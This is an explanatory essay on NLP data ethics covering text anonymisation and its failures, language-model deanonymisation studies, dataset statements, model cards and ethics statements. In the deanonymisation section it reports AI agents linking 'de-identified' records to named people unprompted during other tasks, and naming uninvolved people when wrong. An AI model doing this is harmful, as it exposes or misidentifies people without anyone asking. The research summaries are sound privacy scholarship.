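3. The team generalises the quasi-identifiers. "The only midwife in Port Ellery" identifies Dana almost as well as her name does, so it might become "a health worker in a small town", and the flood might lose its date. The school bus is harder to judge, since no standard list of identifiers includes it.
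4. Somebody checks what remains, ideally by trying to identify Dana from the cleaned text and whatever is public.

The anonymised post might read, "I'm a health worker in a small town. Since a recent flood I've been doing a second job as well. Contact me if you can cover Thursday." This is much safer, but it leaves out most of what would interest a researcher studying how floods affect rural maternity care.

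Hasan and colleagues used entity recognition and a language model to replace identifying details in their police transcripts with placeholders showing the type of detail removed, such as a civilian's name or a location. The placeholders keep a transcript readable, but somebody might still recognise an unusual incident from the news.

### Why a few misses matter

If a tool catches each identifying mention with probability *p*, independently of the others, it catches all *n* mentions in a document with probability *p*^*n*. A tool that catches 95% of mentions would therefore fully clean only 36% of documents with 20 mentions each (0.95^20), and 8% of documents with 50. To fully clean 95% of documents with 20 mentions each, it would have to catch 99.7% of mentions.

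A single miss does not always identify someone. A missed month is usually harmless, but a surname that the tool masks three times and misses once is still readable. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it occurs, so the misses are concentrated in fewer documents than if they were independent.

An estimate that assumes independent misses can also be too optimistic. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called TEM, which randomly swaps words for similar ones. When a text contained one direct identifier, TEM failed to hide it 33% of the time. If TEM missed each identifier independently at that rate, it would leave at least one of five exposed in 1 − 0.67^5, or 86%, of texts. In the test with five identifiers, it left at least one exposed in 94% of texts.

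### How good are the automatic tools?

Pilán and colleagues had twelve law students go through 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and mark the details that would need masking to hide one person's identity in each. Of the 155,006 mentions of personal information, the students marked only 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63% as quasi-identifiers, and left the rest readable. The share of details masked varied between students, with an average of 68% and a standard deviation of about eight points, so even careful people can't give a machine a single correct answer.

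The team then compared three types of software with the students' choices. A detail counted as protected only if the software masked every mention of it.

- Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, protected 46% of direct identifiers. It missed the court's case numbers, which lead straight to the applicant.
- A general entity-recognition model protected 94% of direct identifiers, but it caught the case numbers only because they happened to look like other numbers it masked. More than half of what it masked could have stayed.
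- A language model trained on the students' choices protected all the direct identifiers and 92% of the quasi-identifiers.

The trained model did about as well on Wikipedia biographies, so it was not limited to legal text. Its training examples took about 400 hours of work, at an average of 22 minutes per judgment. The test measures the model's agreement with the students, not whether anyone could still identify the applicant.

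Krčo and colleagues tested identification more directly. They took combinations of personal details from US census data, added invented names and contact details, and had a language model write all of these into fictional medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. They ran the texts through 12 anonymisation tools and asked another language model to guess the details from what was left. A person counted as re-identified if the guesses included a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers that fewer than five people in the country would probably share them.

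Averaged over the tools, the attacker re-identified 44% of people when the text gave their details in a standard form and 69% when it used slang or odd formatting. When no tool was used, it re-identified nearly everyone. Microsoft's commercial Azure tool did best, at 22% and 33%, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. These rates are high partly because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details already nearly singled them out.

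Conventional tools can also do worse in languages other than English. On a smaller set of texts, the rate for Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Asking the language model GPT-4.1 to remove personal information worked about equally well in all three, with rates of 24% to 26%. Spanish and Chinese are among the languages with the most NLP resources, so conventional tools are probably worse still for Uyghur or Tibetan, whose speakers may have the most to fear from identification.

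The best results came from having a language model repeatedly try to guess personal details from the text and rewrite it to prevent such guesses. When Krčo and colleagues gave the model a list of all 15 kinds of detail that mattered, re-identification fell to 2% for details in standard form, but it was 44% when the list included only five. A team with real data rarely knows the complete list in advance, so 44% is probably more realistic.

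### When the original is still online

Pilán and colleagues had to tell their students to assume that the judgments were not on the court's website. Otherwise masking would have been pointless, because anyone could search for a phrase from the masked version and find the original. Researchers who release public social media posts have the same problem, but they cannot assume that the originals are unavailable.

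In *Don't quote me* (2018), Ayers, Caputi and colleagues examined 112 health research papers from 2015 and 2016 that used Twitter data. Of these, 81 quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quoted words, they identified at least one quoted user in 68 of those papers (84%). Only one of the 112 papers reported that the researchers had obtained consent to disclose identifying information. A quoted tweet stays in the journal even if the person who wrote it later deletes it or makes their account private.

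Practice seems to have changed little. *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, a later review of 108 health studies, found that 76 quoted posts in their original language, and 52 of those used only word-for-word quotations. Just 17 of the 52 reported removing names and other identifying details, and doing so would not have stopped anyone from searching for the quotation.

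Neither study covered NLP datasets, but a dataset of unaltered posts is in effect thousands of quotations. Paraphrasing the posts would defeat an exact search, but it would also ruin the dataset for anyone studying how people write.

### Language models as investigators

Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary prose took a patient and fairly skilled person. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models could do part of the work. They collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including location, age, income and occupation. The best of nine models matched the labels about 85% of the time with its first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour. GPT-4 placed one commuter in Melbourne because they mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers there use. The models could still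 infer many attributes after a commercial tool had anonymised the text, because such tools do not detect regional expressions. However, inferring someone's age and city still falls short of identifying them.

Since then, models have gained web search, and researchers have used them to find names. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic released interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and matched six of them to particular publications, at a cost of less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author.

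Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That fairly describes what redaction can achieve. However, the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, so some may have expected more protection.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with web search could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts. The users had linked their own LinkedIn pages, but the researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers from the summaries. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their real identity to an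 account are easier to find than people who try to hide. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a stalker could easily afford to look for one person, and a police force could investigate 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000.

People can also be identified unintentionally. Ko, Jeong and colleagues found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) that AI agents sometimes linked records to individuals while doing other tasks, though they did so more often when asked. A researcher who gives an agent a "de-identified" dataset to analyse could therefore receive the name of someone in it without asking for it.

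The newest and most systematic test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit and had information about them on public web pages. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so a safeguard on a commercial service would not stop a determined attacker. Without web search, three models still identified 15% to 28% of people from what they had learned in training.

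These people were unusually easy to find. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 convincing matches, or 3.4%. This is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary participant, although they could not confirm the matches and may have missed some correct ones. The risk also grows after release, as models improve and more information about the participants appears online. For example, a scientist whose project was unpublished when they were interviewed becomes easier to identify once the paper comes out.

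An earlier study, which Lermen and colleagues cite, found that even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so thorough anonymisation may still protect people in some settings. All of these attacks were also demonstrations by researchers, which show that re-identification is cheap but not how often anyone does it to a released NLP dataset. That is hard to find out because a successful attacker has no reason to announce it.

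Wrong answers can also harm people who were never in the dataset. When the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific, uninvolved person 82% of the time. A government or an angry mob acting on such an answer would target that person.

### What better protection costs

Wen and Li also measured how much different kinds of cleaning helped. They used 143 interviews from which at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person before any cleaning:

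| Treatment | Share of characters changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking named entities, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking named entities, the standard method, helped least. In 85.3% of the interviews, at least one set-up still identified the person, because a role, a project and a period of years can identify someone without a name. Replacing details with false ones helped most, and prevented every set-up from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. However, some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

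Replacing real details with false ones also makes a dataset less accurate. Changing someone's occupation from nurse to teacher might not matter to a linguist studying sentence structure, but it would matter to a sociologist studying nurses. How much protection a dataset can have therefore depends on what people want to use it for, which the team releasing it can only partly foresee.

Ganesan and colleagues argue that researchers need codes showing which diaries come from the same person, and in what order, to test whether a model works on new people or just recognises those in its training data. The same information lets an attacker combine small clues from dozens of one person's diaries.

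*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that cleaning a dataset can never guarantee privacy, because whether a sentence is private depends on its context and secrets "have no borders". A tool strict enough to catch everything might have to delete nearly all the text. This is a convincing argument against promising anonymity, but a weaker one against cleaning. Removing names and phone numbers still stops a casual reader from identifying people, and the paper accepts that cleaning reduces the risk by some unknown amount.

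### Releasing something else

Some researchers release only the identification numbers of social media posts, which other researchers use to download the text from the platform. Once someone deletes a post, others can no longer download it this way. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* points out that someone who deletes a post may be withdrawing consent for its use. But deleting a post doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded. The dataset also shrinks as people delete posts, so later teams can't repeat the original experiment on the same data. The platform can also start charging for access or end it.

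A dataset that includes posts' identification numbers is not anonymous, because each number leads directly to the author's account for as long as the post is online. If the dataset also labels posts as showing signs of depression, anyone who has it can list real accounts with a guess about each owner's mental health.

Keeping the raw data in-house avoids these problems but, like any restriction on access, disadvantages other researchers. Ganesan and colleagues suggest sharing code, aggregate statistics and the split between training and test data instead. Wen and Li withheld even their artificial interviews, because these describe real people. They are designing a service on which others can run tests under supervision. Releasing a model trained on private data still risks exposing that data, because language models memorise parts of their training text and can reproduce them.

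Another option is to train a model on the private texts and have it write new ones. In theory, these synthetic texts describe no real person. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A False Sense of Privacy* with patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They assumed an attacker who already knew three facts about a patient, and measured how much of the original description the attacker could recover from the most similar released text. The attacker could recover 48% from the synthetic text, compared with 74% from the originals after cleaning by Azure's tool.

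The 74% looks worse than it is, because the measure gave only 85% even for the uncleaned text, and much of what it counts is medical information that a researcher would want to keep. The danger is that someone who knows a few facts about a patient can find that patient's record and read the rest. Synthetic text reduced this danger but did not remove it.

Differential privacy adds a mathematical guarantee. While the model trains, the software limits each record's influence and adds random noise. Adding or removing any one record then changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. At *ε* = 3, this maximum factor is about 20.

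Xin and colleagues found that this protected the descriptions far better, with at most 10% of the information recoverable, but made the text almost useless. A language model answered 69% of the exam questions correctly with the original descriptions, 61% with ordinary synthetic ones and 41% with private ones at *ε* = 3, below the 44% it got with no description. One generated description contradicted itself by listing both good general health with no abnormalities and tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

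Recovery was just as low at *ε* = 1,024, where the factor *e*^*ε* has 445 digits and the guarantee means nothing in practice, so much of the protection in this experiment probably came from damage to the text. The generator was GPT-2, a very old model by the standards of the field, and a better model might write more useful text under the same guarantee.

The guarantee also usually covers a single record rather than everything a person wrote. If someone wrote *k* of the posts in a dataset, the bound for all their posts weakens to roughly *e*^(*kε*), so for 50 posts at *ε* = 3 the exponent is 150. Researchers can instead protect each author's posts as a unit, but this generally takes more noise, and the text in these experiments was already of little use.

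## Do dataset statements change how data is used?

A dataset statement describes a dataset without changing it, unlike anonymisation, which removes information. In the 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, some participants said such statements were helpful for outlining the limitations and risks of their research. People who misuse data can ignore these statements, so any effect on misuse has to come through other readers.

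### What goes into a data statement

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) provides the main form for dataset statements in NLP. In it, "speakers" are the people whose language is in the data, even if they wrote it rather than spoke it, and "annotators" are the people who labelled it. The right-hand column below shows the form filled in for an invented dataset of 12,000 comments from the fan forums of British football clubs, each labelled as hateful or not.

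| Element | What it records | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the team chose, and why | 10,000 comments containing any of 40 insulting words, and 2,000 chosen at random, for research on automatic moderation |
| Language variety | A standard language code and a description | en-GB; informal British English with some northern dialect |
| Speaker demographic | Number of speakers, age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social class, any disordered speech | About 2,100 accounts; probably mostly men; nothing else known |
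| Annotator demographic | Similar details for the annotators, and any relevant training | Six middle-class students in their twenties, four of them women; five white, one Asian; all native English speakers; no training in linguistics |
| Speech situation | Time and place, spoken or written, edited or spontaneous, live or delayed, intended audience | August 2023 to May 2024, online; written, spontaneous, mostly delayed; for other fans |
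| Text characteristics | Genre and topic | Short comments on matches and players; most of the abuse concerns race or nationality |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions, for audio or video | Not applicable |
| Other | Anything else relevant, such as who selected the texts | Two researchers who do not follow football chose the 40 words |
| Provenance appendix | Statements for any older datasets inside the new one | None |

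A careful reader could work out that a classifier trained on these comments may miss abuse that contains none of the 40 words. In a statement for a real collection of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, Bender and Friedman recorded the surprising detail that about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show.

The full statement belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset. Later papers that use the data should include a summary of 60 to 100 words with a link to the full version. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing the full version takes no more than two or three hours once the information is available.

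The data statement's designers wanted it to reduce bias and show how far results generalise. In one of their imagined scenarios, an American hospital shares software that uses tweets to spot disease outbreaks with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The software works badly there because one component was trained to recognise English from edited American and British text, and it discards most local tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have let the Nigerian hospital's staff notice the mismatch before they installed the software.

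Data statements could also help people misuse software. The people it is used on would be better off if it failed, but a data statement could show how to fix it. For example, a government agency might learn from one that a Uyghur dataset contains only news articles, and that its monitoring software won't work well without informal messages. Bender and Friedman even advise groups that keep their datasets private, such as the US National Security Agency, to write data statements for internal use.

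### Stating an intended use

None of the nine elements covers what others should or should not do with the data. The curation rationale comes closest, but it gives only the team's own reasons for choosing the texts. Other kinds of documentation address use directly. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a datasheet for any kind of dataset, with a section on uses. Model cards describe trained models rather than datasets, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* tells authors to include the model's intended uses and limitations. The site's template for dataset cards also includes the intended use, as part of a short summary.

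The football team could add a sentence like this under "Other": "For research on moderation in which a person reviews each decision; not for identifying or punishing individual fans." Unlike a licence, the sentence would have no legal force, and it would not stop a police force that wanted to identify fans. It might still influence someone whose work the police would rely on, such as a student about to merge the comments into a larger collection, or an engineer whose employer has been asked to build the identification tool.

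*Datasheets for Datasets* points out that unintentional misuse is more likely when developers are not experts in the subject, and a warning is most useful to those developers. But it can only help if the dataset's creators foresee the harmful use and later users see the warning. Data often loses its licence information as people copy and merge it, and a sentence about intended use is probably at least as easy to lose.

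### How often people fill in the forms

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a card with anything written in it. Those datasets received 95.0% of all downloads, so most people who download a dataset get some documentation. Cards for less popular datasets were much less complete. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets that nobody had downloaded. A labelled dataset in Uyghur or Tibetan would probably be among the less popular ones, even though it might be the data that someone planning misuse lacks.

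The popular cards also contain very little about risks. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. Five people rated a random sample of 150 cards on seven aspects, and guidance on usage scored lowest, at 1.14 out of 5. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards and found that only 9% had anything in the considerations section.

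Model cards have similar gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, compared with 39.0% among the 100 most downloaded models. Of the filled-in sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned misapplications, such as malicious use or use in high-stakes decisions.

A section can also look complete but contain no information, because some software creates cards with default text such as "More information needed". In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) removed this text before counting. They found that only 2.2% of the 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024 had documented risks, biases or limitations. That is a share of all usable models, including those without cards. Liang and colleagues' 17.4% is a share of models with cards, which were fewer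 than half of the total, so the comparable figure is about 7.5%. Default text probably explains part of the difference, but the site had also grown greatly between the two counts, and individuals rather than organisations had contributed most of the models.

More accurate models were less likely to have their risks documented. Among 789 language models that had competed on a public leaderboard, Chakraborti and colleagues found that an accuracy score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks, after controlling for factors such as model size and team size. This is unfortunate, because someone who wants to misuse a model would presumably prefer one that works well.

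The newest count is more encouraging. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that roughly 60% addressed out-of-scope uses (those the model is not meant for). However, its sample is far smaller than the others, and the count includes cards that covered the topic only briefly. Chae and colleagues also found that most popular models do not refer to an acceptable-use policy, which suggests that guidance on use is still far from standard.

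Lack of time is not the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues needed only about 40 minutes to write a detailed model card. They mention a Hugging Face study in which users found the sections on uses and limitations hardest to write. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions taken from the datasheet form. They did not see how the questions related to responsible AI and wanted software to do as much of the documentation as possible.

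Automation increases documentation. Liang and colleagues found that software had written about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. A program can estimate a model's carbon emissions from its training run, but working out who might want to misuse a dataset takes some knowledge of the people in it.

Conferences could make data statements compulsory, but Bender and Friedman foresaw problems with this. In their imagined scenario, which begins in 2026, ACL introduces such a rule. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls, because the conferences reject those with missing or inadequate statements. Some researchers also stop creating new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy.

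### Evidence of effects

When Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, they said that nobody could test the effects in advance. The best test of a similar document since then is by Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave machine learning engineers a facial recognition problem and unfamiliar training data, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The engineers who also received a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, and relied heavily on the datasheet to understand the issues in detail. According to course slides by Mishra, the study had 23 participants, and all but one of those who received a datasheet opened it.

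This is good evidence that a datasheet can help people who read it. The engineers knew a researcher was listening, though, which may have made them more diligent than they would be at work. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were so few participants. Boyd distinguishes between recognising an ethical problem, understanding its particulars and judging what to do about it. The main findings concern the first two, so they don't show that an engineer with a datasheet would refuse to use the data.

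Liang and colleagues ran a larger experiment outside the laboratory. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. It also tracked 92 similar models whose documentation it did not change.

Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both batches, so it doesn't explain the difference very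 well.

More downloads are not evidence of less misuse. If documentation makes a model more attractive or easier to use, some of the extra users could misuse it. People might also download a model, read about its limits and then use it more carefully, but download counts wouldn't show this.

A better study would compare a dataset's stated purpose with what later papers and products did with it, ideally for similar datasets with and without a warning. Peng and colleagues found that researchers kept using image datasets that had been withdrawn. A withdrawal is a much stronger signal than a sentence about intended use, so a sentence would probably have less effect, unless the researchers hadn't heard of the withdrawal. In that case, a notice attached to every copy might have helped.

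### Could a statement help a misuser?

Documentation can also help misusers find sensitive data. In its template for dataset cards, Hugging Face asks whether the data contains sensitive information, such as people's ethnic origins, finances or health. With an honest answer, careful users know to protect the data, but misusers looking for such information also know it is there. When the dataset is public, this probably saves a misuser only some time, since they could download it and look. It matters more when the dataset is gated but its description is public, because a misuser can then use the description to decide whether to lie to get access.

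Details of how a team found and labelled its data may be more dangerous than a general description. Bender and Friedman put the search terms for the hate-speech tweets in a footnote, to spare readers the slurs, but say that a standalone statement should list them in the main text. That is sensible for hate speech, because users need the list to judge what the data leaves out. But if a dataset contained the coded phrases that dissidents use to get past a censor, a list of its search terms would help the censor. Rogers and colleagues warn that it may sometimes be unsafe to release even the instructions for annotators, much less the data.

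The annotators may also be at risk. The statement for the hate-speech tweets gives the genders, ethnic backgrounds and native languages of 16 expert annotators, only one of whom is a native speaker of both Arabic and Danish. Someone who knew the research group might recognise that person, and people who label racist and sexist posts have good reason to fear harassment. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking annotators for permission to publish their details.

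The main reply to these worries is that reviewers and hosting sites need documentation too. A conference reviewer who reads that a dataset contains posts about mental illness can ask about consent before the paper comes out. Without a statement, the reviewer might have to read the data to find this out, and few would have the time.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Hugging Face tool that scans model cards for missing sections. Developers or moderators can also tag a model as not suitable for all audiences. According to ConductAtlas' *hugging face model card guidelines*, the site then displays a notice on the model's page. Both measures are mild and depend on somebody describing the model honestly. A scanner can check that a risks section contains text, but it cannot easily check whether the text is true, and a developer who built a model to harass people is unlikely to admit it there.

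Researchers could publish a dataset's intended use and the kind of sensitive content it contains, but give the search terms and annotation instructions only to reviewers and to people whose access they have approved. Reviewers would still have what they need, and someone who wanted to misuse the data would learn little more than that it exists. But other researchers would have to apply for access before they could judge whether the data suited their work.

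## What do ethics statements say, and do they change the research?

An ethics statement is a section of a paper where the authors discuss the ethical issues their work raises and how it might affect people. It can cover more than a dataset statement, such as the method, the trained model and decisions about release. Some participants in the 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues counted ethics statements among their measures against misuse. Like dataset statements, they can prevent misuse only if they lead the authors or a reader to act differently.

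### What conferences ask for

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a "broader impact" statement in every paper. Authors had to discuss good and bad consequences, and the section did not count towards the page limit. If their work was very theoretical, they could write that the requirement did not apply. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the rules on rejection seemed to conflict. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but they reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. An author who had thought of a serious misuse therefore couldn't know whether describing it would count against the paper.

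NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year and replaced it with a checklist, which it described in its ethics guidelines as a consolidation of the earlier effort (NeurIPS, 2021). Authors now had to say whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, but they could put the discussion anywhere in the paper. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). The discussion also began to count towards the page limit. NeurIPS added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for something else. The current checklist, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), still includes an instruction to consider harm from intentional misuse.

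ACL's conferences were less strict. For ACL 2021, authors could add an optional ethics section that didn't count toward the page limit. If a paper used sensitive data or worked on a sensitive task without sufficiently discussing the ethical issues, the conference might accept it only conditionally. ACL Rolling Review still treats the ethics section as optional, but it requires a section on limitations.

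Papers that show how to make a model or another technology behave harmfully face a stricter rule. The AACL 2025 Student Research Workshop's *Author Guidelines* say that ACL policy requires authors to contact the developers before submitting, wait at least 30 days before going public, and document this in the ethics section. The section then records something the authors have done, and the developers get time to fix the problem.

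### A weak statement and a useful one

Suppose a team has built a program that identifies the author of an anonymous post by comparing its style with signed writing. A weak statement about misuse might read:

> Like any technology, our method could be misused by malicious actors. We encourage everyone to use it responsibly.

This is more useful:

> An employer or a police force could identify an anonymous critic by running our program on the critic's posts and on texts signed by suspects. With 50 suspects, the program names the right person 71% of the time when it has 2,000 words by the critic, and 12% of the time when it has 200. We are publishing the code but not the trained model, which we will share only with researchers who study ways to disguise a writer's style.

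A useful ethics statement names the likely misusers, how they would misuse the work, and the precaution taken, whereas a weak one would fit almost any NLP paper. For example, someone who advises anonymous writers could learn from a useful statement in a paper on identifying authors that writing less is much safer. If the precaution is withholding the model, readers can also check whether the researchers have kept their word by looking for it online.

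The useful statement tells an employer how much text to collect, but the paper's results would contain the same numbers. Withholding the model is what hinders the employer. If the team had uploaded the model, even with the same statement in the paper, the statement would not have made misuse any harder.

### What authors write

Two of the four main analyses of real statements cover NeurIPS 2020. The other two cover NLP: *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2022) and *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), whose collection is called EthiCon.

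| Study | Statements covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | All 1,898 from NeurIPS 2020 | Software counted words; people read those of 60 words or fewer to see which authors had opted out |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues | A random 300 from NeurIPS 2020 | One researcher sorted passages into themes and discussed them with the others |
| Benotti and Blackburn | 90, from 572 long papers at ACL 2021 | Two people recorded whether each mentioned benefits, harms or vulnerable groups |
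| Karamolegkou and colleagues | 1,580 from 2022 and 2023, from ACL's online archive | Two people listed the concerns in each, and a third settled disagreements |

Most NLP authors leave out an ethics section when it is optional. Benotti and Blackburn found one in 90 papers, 15.7% of the total, and the share at ACL rose to 23.3% the following year. The statements in EthiCon come from 14% of the papers searched for 2022 and 23% of those for 2023. Both teams searched for section headings, so they will have missed discussions of ethics elsewhere in a paper.

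The statements are usually short. At NeurIPS the average was 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. About 10% of authors opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theoretical work (25%) and rare in applied work (2%).

The ethics statements in the 35 NLP papers at NeurIPS averaged 340 words, about twice the overall average. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper was one of the 35, and its statement ran to 4,337 words. Without it, the NLP average falls to 223 words, still above the 166 in computer vision. The GPT-3 statement discusses misuse in detail, and some of the paper's authors contributed mainly this kind of analysis. OpenAI also didn't release the model's weights, but it had already held back GPT-2 the year before, so the statement probably explained an existing policy rather than causing a new one.

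Authors write about benefits more often than harms. At ACL 2021, 74% of the ethics sections named benefits, 52% named potential harms and 23% named harms to vulnerable groups. Only 47 of the 572 papers, or 8%, had an ethics section that named any harm. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms and found a similar but smaller imbalance, with an average of 4.6 words like "positive" and 3.6 like "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a medical use without calling it positive.

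Misuse was among the most common concerns in EthiCon, along with bias and privacy. The other studies give less precise evidence. Benotti and Blackburn did not count misuse separately, partly because they thought it was unclear what the term covers. The word "malicious" appeared 113 times in the 1,898 NeurIPS statements, so at most 6% of them used it, although authors can describe misuse in other words.

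Nanayakkara and colleagues identified misuse by malicious actors as a theme but did not count how often it appeared. Many of the examples they quote are not very useful. Some authors described benefits at length and added a brief caveat near the end, such as "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Others were more informative. One team noted that making neural networks cheaper to run could also make heavy surveillance cheaper, a plausible route to misuse that a reader might not have thought of.

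Another team, which had improved a method for working out the shape of people's bodies from images, argued that its work was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on what anyone could already do. This may well be true of that paper, but nearly every author can say the same, and many small improvements together can make an impractical form of surveillance practical.

Of the 300 statements sampled, only 24% indicated who might be responsible for dealing with a negative consequence. Authors named themselves, companies, policymakers, practitioners or the research community in general. Once authors have released a model without restrictions, it is hard to see how a practitioner or policymaker could keep it from misusers.

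### Disclaimers

Many ethics statements are disclaimers saying that the work raises no ethical concerns, that the authors paid annotators fairly, or that they followed ACL's code of ethics. Benotti and Blackburn found that 20% of sections named no benefits, harms or vulnerable groups, and most of these were disclaimers. In EthiCon, disclaimers were the most common type of content, and over a third of the statements raised no concern. The two studies classified statements differently, so the higher figure does not show that disclaimers became more common.

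A disclaimer can be reasonable. Karamolegkou and colleagues end their own ethics statement by saying that they foresee no major risks, which seems right because their dataset consists of paragraphs that other people have already published. Telling an honest disclaimer from a careless one would require assessing the research as well as the statement, which none of the four studies did.

Identifying the concerns in ethics statements would be difficult to automate. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested whether language models could do it, and the models often listed concerns that the authors had denied having. In one statement, for example, the authors wrote that they foresaw no significant harm and that their work protected privacy, but three of the four models listed privacy or harm as a concern. Simple counts of words like "privacy" have the same weakness.

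### Does ethics review make authors name more harms?

The best hint that anything makes these statements more candid comes from ACL 2021. Of the 90 papers, 48 had been flagged by at least one reviewer as needing an ethics review. The statements in flagged papers were more likely than the others to name harms (69% against 43%) and to mention vulnerable groups (38% against 12%). They were also longer, averaging 46 lines against 26. Flagged and unflagged papers mentioned benefits about equally often.

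Benotti and Blackburn suggest that ethics review may help authors think more deeply. It probably did add some text, because the ethics committee accepted 28 papers conditionally, usually asking authors to discuss the issues it had raised. But reviewers send a paper to ethics review because it looks risky, and there are more harms to name in a risky paper. Suppose that authors name harms in 70% of risky papers and 40% of other papers, with or without ethics review. If reviewers picked out exactly the risky papers, authors would name harms in 70% of the reviewed papers and 40% of the rest, even though the review had no effect.

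The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. They imply that 33 reviewed and 18 unreviewed statements named harms, or 51 in all, but the paper's table lists 47. If the four extra statements all belong to the reviewed group, the share of that group naming harms falls to 60%, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Comparing each paper's first submission with its final version would show what authors added after review. A conference could also send papers to ethics review at random, which would remove the difference in risk between reviewed and unreviewed papers. Either test would measure what authors write, but not what they release.

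### What statements are for

The most modest aim of an ethics statement is to make authors think. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the NeurIPS requirement. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% had asked for outside help, and some supporters of the requirement most valued the thinking it prompted. Two hours may be enough to notice an obvious misuse, but not to find out what tools a police force already has or how it might use a new one.

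An ethics statement can also warn readers about misuse, including those who have to defend against it. But it comes after the paper's conclusion, where many people may not see it. Benotti and Blackburn found that almost none of the recorded talks from ACL 2021 mentioned ethics, so people who watched the talk instead of reading the paper would usually have missed any warning.

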